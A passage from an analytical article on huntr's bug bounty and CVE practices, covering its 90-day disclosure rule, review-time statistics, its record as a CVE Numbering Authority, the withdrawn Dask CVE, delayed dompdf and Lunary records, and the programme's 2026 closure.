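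Competitions avoid most of these problems, but a successful attack may still earn nothing if enough other people succeeded faster or in fewer words. If 500 people entered Inside Job, at least 455 would win nothing, and the average winnings would be $30 per entrant. Bounty hunters faced a similar risk from duplicates, which made up most of the reports displayed for MLflow. They could reduce that risk by choosing a less popular project, whereas everyone in a competition attacks the same agents.

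Maintainers no longer have to do unpaid checking for huntr, but they have lost the fix bounties. Judging by the older averages, few will miss the money. They lose more because huntr no longer pays researchers to examine their code.

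## Publication after 90 days and the assignment of CVE numbers

Under its September 2025 guidelines, huntr scheduled reports on open-source software for publication 90 days after researchers created them, even if nobody had fixed the flaw. It could issue CVE identifiers itself and published more than 2,300 CVE records. Some appeared months or years late, and huntr withdrew one, about a program called Dask, within a week.

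### The 90-day rule

Time spent on triage counted towards the 90 days. If huntr's staff took until 15 April to accept a report submitted on 1 March 2026, only 45 days remained before it was due to be published on 30 May. Maintainers could ask for a reasonable extension, but the guidelines did not define "reasonable" or set a maximum.

Huntr previously kept reports private until the maintainer supplied a fix. This hid the details from attackers, but if a maintainer never replied, users could remain unaware of a flaw indefinitely. In its 2023 FAQ, huntr said it wanted to be able to publish reports when maintainers were uncooperative or unresponsive. The 90-day limit made that possible, but it also gave attackers descriptions of some unrepaired flaws, often with a working proof of concept.

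There is little sign that attackers made much use of these reports. RadicalNotion.AI's *What is the @huntr_ai CNA?* reports that, as of June 2026, none of the CVEs huntr had published under its newer name, huntr_ai, were in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. However, the catalogue cannot include vulnerabilities whose exploitation nobody noticed.

### How the timer affected the statistics

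Ayala and Garcia's 2025 poster draws on 6,427 huntr reports, some from as early as August 2019. Reports about AI software took 85.7 days to review on average, and Ayala and Garcia conclude that AI flaws take longer to resolve than others.

The table compares their review times with those for older huntr and HackerOne reports, few of which were about AI. Ayala, Tung and Garcia (2025) collected the older reports in *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports*.

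| Time taken | Older reports with a CVE | Older reports without a CVE | AI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a day | 16.2% | 21.7% | 1.3% |
| One day to two weeks | 33.2% | 31.3% | 0.9% |
| Two weeks to a month | 14.9% | 12.0% | 1.1% |
| One to three months | 20.5% | 16.9% | 81.5% |

About half of the older reports took two weeks or less, compared with 2.2% of the AI reports. The 90-day timer probably explains most of this difference. Ayala and Garcia collected the date of each report and the date huntr made it public. If they measured the time between these dates, a report published on schedule would count as taking about 90 days, even if the maintainer had accepted it in the first week. Staff were also supposed to decide unanswered reports within 45 days, so triage alone is unlikely to have produced an average of almost 86 days.

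The 90-day timer can't explain every case. About 15% of the AI reports took more than three months, perhaps because maintainers had asked for extensions. The others must therefore have averaged less than 85.7 days, so some finished before day 90.

The fix rates, 50.5% for AI flaws and 99.7% for others, are even harder to compare, because huntr seldom published the older flaws until someone had fixed them. The 50.5% is closer to a true repair rate, though it may be too low, because huntr relied on people to tell it about fixes, and maintainers who had stopped reading its reports had little reason to tell it. AI software may still be harder to repair, but showing this would require the older reports that huntr never published.

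### From a reserved number to a security alert

The CVE Program, an international effort, authorises organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to assign identifiers within an agreed scope. Many are software makers, and others include bug bounty companies and national security teams. A flaw reported through huntr would normally reach the software's users in four steps:

1. The CNA reserves an identifier. At this stage the public list shows only that somebody has reserved it.
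2. The CNA publishes a record that names at least one affected product and the type of flaw. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a CNA that makes an identifier public should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72.
3. The NVD takes in the record and may add its own severity score.
4. GitHub imports the entry into its own database of security advisories. Once GitHub's staff have reviewed an advisory, a tool called Dependabot alerts projects that use the affected software.

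A delay at one step usually holds up the rest. Ayala and colleagues found that 99.3% of GitHub's advisories referred to the NVD in November 2023, so a flaw missing from the NVD would seldom produce an alert. GitHub also had a backlog of 30,720 unreviewed advisories added since a bulk import in June 2022. At its average rate of 5.89 reviews a day, clearing them would have taken about 14 years.

### Huntr's record as a CNA

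Huntr became a CNA in April 2021. The CVE Program's announcement, *New CNA* (2021), gives huntr's scope as "Vulnerabilities in third-party code reported to huntr.dev". Huntr's root, or supervising organisation, was MITRE, the US non-profit that is also the CVE Program's secretariat.

RadicalNotion.AI's *What is the @huntrdev CNA?* counts 1,582 CVE records that huntr published under the name huntrdev, none of them in the two years before the count. Huntrdev's successor, huntr_ai, had published 758 by June 2026. About 69% of the huntr_ai records were high or critical severity, up from 51% of the huntrdev records.

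Huntr_ai was still a CNA under MITRE in October 2026, according to an entry in GCVE (2024), a European vulnerability database. It had published 41 records in the previous 180 days, or about seven a month, compared with an average of about 29 a month in the two years to June. A drop was to be expected because huntr had stopped taking open-source reports partway through those 180 days.

RadicalNotion.AI gives huntr_ai an A for data quality because its records consistently include the product, the severity score and the type of flaw. The grade does not measure whether that information is correct. For example, a record in GCVE describes how logged-in users of Lunary, a platform for AI developers, could see account recovery codes. Huntr scored the flaw 9.1 because it assumed an attacker needed no account. The NVD scored it 8.1 because it assumed the attacker did need one, which fits huntr's own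 description better.

### Who decided whether a flaw got a CVE

By September 2025, huntr's staff could overrule a maintainer who refused a CVE for a flaw that endangered many users. Ayala and colleagues report that, under an earlier rule, huntr needed the maintainer's permission unless the project was among the most popular 40% of packages or repositories on GitHub. The later rule was better aimed at dangerous flaws but less predictable, because staff had to judge the risk.

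Both rules gave most maintainers more say than the CVE Program requires. The program advises CNAs to agree when a software maker says a vulnerability exists. It does not advise them to agree when the maker denies one, although a maker that is itself a CNA gets the first chance to decide. A CNA that cannot reach a clear decision should assign an identifier. The program also advises assigning one whether or not a fix exists.

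Ayala and colleagues read 250 bounty reports without CVEs and found that the maintainer gave no reason for not requesting one in 70% of them. In another 20.4%, the maintainer pointed to a fix or said that the fix made the attack impossible. That is a poor reason, because people may still be running the older version. They conclude that 90.4% of the reports lacked a valid reason. Some of these reports may not have deserved a CVE, since a maintainer may have had a good reason and not written it down.

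Maintainers may also have wanted to avoid the extra work. Reports with CVEs took longer to resolve, and 46 of the 49 maintainers Ayala and colleagues asked said this matched their experience. Their most common explanation was that these flaws were more complex and severe. Seventeen mentioned the formal process, and 16 mentioned limited resources or fear of public scrutiny.

As of March 2026, huntr gave fewer assurances to researchers who found flaws in model files, promising them neither a CVE nor a publication date. The two are related because a CNA must not assign a CVE to a flaw that it does not expect anyone to make public.

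Some of the model file findings that huntr wanted most may not qualify for a CVE number. The CVE Program generally does not count evading an imperfect detection tool as a vulnerability, which would exclude many ways of getting a malicious model past a scanner. It also does not count general-purpose malicious code. A flaw in the program that loads the model can qualify, but the software's maker, rather than huntr, may assign the number. For example, Mevlüt Akçam, a researcher on huntr, found that a malformed Keras model could run an attacker's code when someone loaded it. According to huntr, Google filed the CVE for that flaw, CVE-2025-1550.

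### The Dask record

Dask is a Python library that spreads large calculations over many computers. Huntr's record for CVE-2024-10096 described how an attacker could run commands on a Dask server by sending it a malicious pickle object. Huntr scored the flaw 9.8 out of 10. According to the history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-10096* (2025), huntr reserved the identifier on 17 October 2024, published the record on 20 March 2025 and withdrew it six days later.

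GitHub issued its own advisory less than two and a half hours after huntr published the record, according to the timestamps in GCVE's *GHSA-xqgj-r6xv-9cw4* (2025). GitHub later withdrew the advisory "because it describes intended functionality", according to the notice reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2024-10096* (2025). Dask is meant to run code that its users send it, so running commands on a Dask server is a flaw only if the attacker has bypassed a protection that should have kept them out.

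The Dask report would have looked eligible under huntr's later guidelines, which covered pickle attacks on servers and did not exempt servers designed to run users' code. If huntr kept its 2023 promise to have someone approve every report before publishing a CVE, the reviewer either did not know what Dask was for or thought the reported behaviour was a vulnerability anyway.

The withdrawn record gives only the fact that the CNA rejected or withdrew it. *CVE-2024-10096* (2025), published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, has the same wording. The current CNA rules require an explanation when a CNA rejects a published record. Without one, anyone who finds the CVE number in an old security scan has to look elsewhere to learn that Dask was working as designed.

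PyTorch's developers raised a similar objection to CVE-2024-5480, a CVE about PyTorch. Bonaccorso (2024), in *Bug#1072969*, closed the matching bug report at Debian, a Linux distribution. Bonaccorso thought it was probably not a real problem and pointed to PyTorch's security policy on its distributed features, which run one job across several machines. The CVE was still in force then, in October 2024.

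Under the rules that took effect on 25 August 2026, anyone may dispute a CVE. The CVE Program expects the CNA to try to settle the dispute with the people involved first, and has a formal procedure if they cannot agree. A CNA may reject the record if it decides that no vulnerability exists. A record can also stay public with a "disputed" tag, which must come with an explanation. The tag suits cases where people agree on what the software does but not on whether it is a flaw.

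Rejected records are fairly common. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026) counted 1,648 among 40,480 CVE records for 2025, or about 4%, so the Dask case is not strong evidence that huntr was unusually careless. The NVD listed the Dask record within about six minutes, which shows how quickly a doubtful record can spread.

### Records that came out late

Ayala and colleagues found 47 CVEs that were missing from the NVD and emailed MITRE about them. Four had entered the NVD since the researchers collected their data, and MITRE added 12 more after the email. MITRE attributed 27 of the remaining 31 to CNAs that had not yet published their records. It had not known that the other four flaws were public. The study's summary attributes all 31 to late publication, but its detailed account supports that explanation for only 27.

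One of the 47 was CVE-2021-3902, a critical flaw in dompdf, a PHP library that turns web pages into PDF files. An attacker could use a malicious image file to make a server send requests on their behalf. Huntr reserved the identifier on 24 October 2021 but did not publish the record until 15 November 2024, according to MITRE's *Improper Restriction of XML External Entity Reference in dompdf/dompdf* (2024).

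The NVD's *CVE-2021-3902* (2024) shows that version 2.0.0 fixed the flaw. Dompdf's developers released the first 2.x version in 2022, but in late 2023 GitHub still had no advisory to prompt other projects to upgrade. Ayala and colleagues found that 61 of 100 popular projects using dompdf supported only versions older than 2.0. Fewer than 61 may have been open to attack, because some may never have handled images from strangers.

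In that first study, about 1.5% of the bounty reports with CVEs had no NVD entry; for the AI flaws in the 2025 poster, the figure was 44.4%. Ayala and Garcia attribute these missing entries partly to the NVD, which they say stopped taking in CVEs in 2024 and received more than it could process.

Huntr's own delays may have mattered more. It reserved the identifier for the Lunary flaw on 9 April 2024 but did not publish the record until 14 November, 219 days later. The NVD then listed it within 41 minutes. Huntr published the Dask record 154 days after reserving its identifier, although this delay spared Dask some unwarranted attention.

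Huntr also seems to have published records in batches. The dompdf record came out the day after the Lunary one. Another record appeared within two minutes of Dask's, and huntr later rejected it as a duplicate (GCVE, 2025). Ayala and Garcia stopped collecting reports on 25 February 2025, about three weeks before this second group came out, so they would have counted such CVEs as missing if the reports were already public. A few records cannot explain the whole 44.4%, but in the cases with exact times, the long wait came before huntr published the record.

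### Identifiers left over from the closure

When huntr locked the open-source programme on 31 July 2026, some unprocessed reports may already have had CVE numbers reserved for them. The CNA rules require huntr to reject CVE numbers that it has not used or published, but huntr's FAQ on the closure does not mention these numbers. If huntr did reject them, a maintainer who later announces one of these flaws will need a new number from another CNA.

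Reports created after 2 May 2026 had not reached their 90th day by the lock. Huntr said in the FAQ that it would keep unfinished reports private, but it did not say whether it would still publish accepted ones on schedule.

Published CVE records may also become less useful if huntr's report pages go offline. The records for Lunary and dompdf link to those pages for details of the flaws. In its FAQ, huntr did not say whether the pages would stay online. Under the CNA rules, CNAs should keep such links working or archive the pages.

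GitHub can also assign CVEs to flaws that maintainers announce through its Security Advisories, the replacement huntr recommended. In August 2026, Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, said GitHub was taking three to four weeks to assign a CVE, up from two or three days (Willison, 2026). He has been releasing security fixes marked "CVE-PENDING" in the meantime.
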